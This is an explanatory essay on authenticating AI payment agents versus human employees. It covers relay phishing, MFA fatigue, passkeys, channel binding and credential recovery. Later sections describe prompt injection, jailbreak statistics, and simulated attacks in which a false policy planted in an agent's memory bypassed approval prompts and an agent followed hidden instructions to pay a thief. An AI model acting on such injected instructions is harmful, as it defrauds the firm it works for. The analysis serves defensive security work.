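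Extra login checks seem to protect accounts less well as attackers put in more effort. In a 2019 study of Google accounts by Doerfler and colleagues, which Meyer and colleagues cite, these checks stopped all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks.

More recently, Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reported that phishing-resistant MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. But according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*, more than 97% of such attacks are attempts to guess passwords. A defence that stopped all of these and only two thirds of the rest would still block 99%.

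The 99% figure therefore doesn't apply to agents. An agent's key is a long random value that nobody can guess, so even an agent with one factor is safe from the most common attack on people. A second factor is worth adding only if it helps against theft, tampering and deception, which are harder to stop.

### Relayed logins and repeated requests

Attackers often defeat one-time codes by relaying them. Suppose an employee follows a link to a fake copy of the bank's website:

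1. She types her password, and the attacker's server immediately enters it on the real site.
2. The bank sends a code to her phone.
3. She types the code into the fake site, and the attacker's server passes it on before it expires.
4. The bank opens a session for the attacker's server, which can now act as her.

Both factors were genuine and fresh. The weakness is that typing in a code doesn't tie it to a particular connection, as Temoshok and colleagues explain. Criminals can rent a relay called Tycoon2FA instead of building their own. According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape*, phishing that led to Tycoon2FA rose 44% in February 2026, then fell 15% in March, largely because of a coordinated operation against it. March's volume was therefore still about 22% above January's, but well below December's.

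A passkey resists relaying because the browser offers it only on the site it was created for, so the employee has nothing to hand over to a fake site, however convincing. An attacker could still succeed with a fraudulent certificate for the bank's real domain name. Channel binding, a stronger method, prevents this by signing details of the encrypted connection. Those details differ between the employee's connection to the attacker and the attacker's connection to the bank, so the bank rejects the relayed signature.

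Mutual TLS uses channel binding, so an agent that connects to the bank this way already has the stronger protection. DPoP and WIMSE proof tokens include the address of the service, which is closer to what a passkey does. In either case the harness has to make the check, because a fake site could fool a model just as it could fool a person.

An attacker who has someone's password can keep trying to log in, and each attempt sends an approval request to the owner's phone. The owner may eventually lose patience and tap "approve" to stop the requests. Microsoft reported in 2023 that it was seeing about 6,000 such attempts a day.

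Temoshok and colleagues no longer accept a simple tap or a request to compare two numbers, because people approve without comparing. The user must instead transfer a secret from one device to the other, for example by typing a number from the login screen into the phone. If an attacker started the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, where the user can't see it. This stops fatigue attacks but not phishing, because the attacker can still relay the number through a fake page.

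Unlike software, the finance director who approves the agent's payments gets impatient. The bank can limit how many approval requests it sends her, as NIST recommends. Asking her to type a number wouldn't help, for the same reason that CIBA's binding message doesn't.

### What is easier with agents, and what is harder

Temoshok and colleagues prefer sessions to constant checks because people annoyed by frequent logins find ways around them, such as storing a PIN where software can enter it. As a result, even at AAL3 a person may stay logged in for up to 12 hours, and a thief who steals the session can act without further proof. An agent can sign every request, so the bank never has to rely on an earlier login. Kasselman's case for short-lived credentials depends on this difference.

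Agents are also easier to inspect than people. The bank can require a fresh report on an agent's code and prompt before each payment, but it has no comparable way to check whether somebody has bribed an employee overnight.

Replacing a lost credential is also easier for agents. Temoshok and colleagues describe recovery as the weak point in many systems for people, because a help desk has to identify someone who has lost the usual proof, and an impostor can deceive the staff. A SPIRE server can recheck the agent's machine and process and issue a new key without a help-desk conversation.

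Agents are harder to authenticate because they can be copied. If the director seems to log in from Munich and Singapore within ten minutes, the bank has good reason to suspect fraud, but twenty copies of a payments agent may legitimately work at once in several data centres. Ordinary fraud signals can even flag genuine agents. NIST gives a login from a cloud provider's network as an example of a suspicious one, but many genuine agents run on those networks.

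Agents are also updated frequently, and an update can change an agent's hash and its pattern of actions at once, whereas an employee who learns a new procedure keeps the same fingerprint. The key may be the only evidence that stays the same, so the firm should avoid replacing the key and the software together.

The bank also must not mistake an agent for the person who authorised it. Temoshok and colleagues forbid a service to treat an access token alone as a sign that the user is present, since tokens can remain valid long after the user has left. If the payments agent presents a token that the director granted in March, the bank knows that she authorised access then, but not whether she is present now.

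### The deceived employee

The closest human equivalent of prompt injection is invoice fraud. An employee logs in with a passkey, reads an e-mail that seems to come from the company's founder, and pays the false invoice attached to it. Stronger authentication wouldn't have helped, because the employee's login was legitimate. The campaign that Trent describes used e-mails that targeted both people and agents.

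Temoshok and colleagues write that when users knowingly help an attacker, "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective". An honest employee who has been tricked presents the same problem. Companies rely on other controls here, such as a second approver, similar to those in the payments agent's policy.

Agents are more exposed than employees in some respects. An attacker can rent the same model, practise on it until an instruction works, and then use it on all twenty copies. A trick that deceives one employee may fail on a colleague, who may also warn everyone else. An employee who pays 30 invoices a day also works more slowly than software, which limits the damage.

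Browsers have a related problem called cross-site request forgery. While the director is logged in to the bank, a malicious page in another tab makes her browser send a payment request, and the browser may attach her session cookie. To prevent this, Temoshok and colleagues require websites to put a session identifier in such requests and check it, so the malicious page's request fails because the page doesn't know the identifier. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate the firm's instructions from a supplier's text, and Agent-Sentry's record of where each value came from is only approximate.

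### Attacks on agents in the field

Microsoft (2026) reports that malicious link injection made up 52% of the attack activity it observed against AI systems on its Azure cloud. Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) made up 16%, abuse of tools and agents 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials 10%. If payments agents faced the same mix, better authentication would directly address only about a tenth of the activity. That tenth could still cause much of the harm, since a stolen credential may be worth far more to a thief than a malicious link.

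These figures don't compare agents with several factors to agents with one, so they can't show how much the extra factors help. Microsoft also reports that in its own simulated attacks, people ignored approval prompts or a false policy planted in the agent's memory bypassed them.

A study of agents like Microsoft's study of human accounts would follow many agents for several months, some with only a bearer token and others with a hardware-held key and attestation, and count the break-ins in each group. Shared keys would make this difficult, because investigators often couldn't tell which agent an attacker had used. Help Net Security reports that many organisations have gaps in MFA for service accounts and other non-human identities.

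The study would also need a broader measure of failure that includes harmful payments as well as stolen credentials. Meyer and colleagues counted accounts that an outsider had broken into. By that measure, a payments agent that follows hidden instructions and sends €8,000 to a thief would count as secure, because nobody else used its account.
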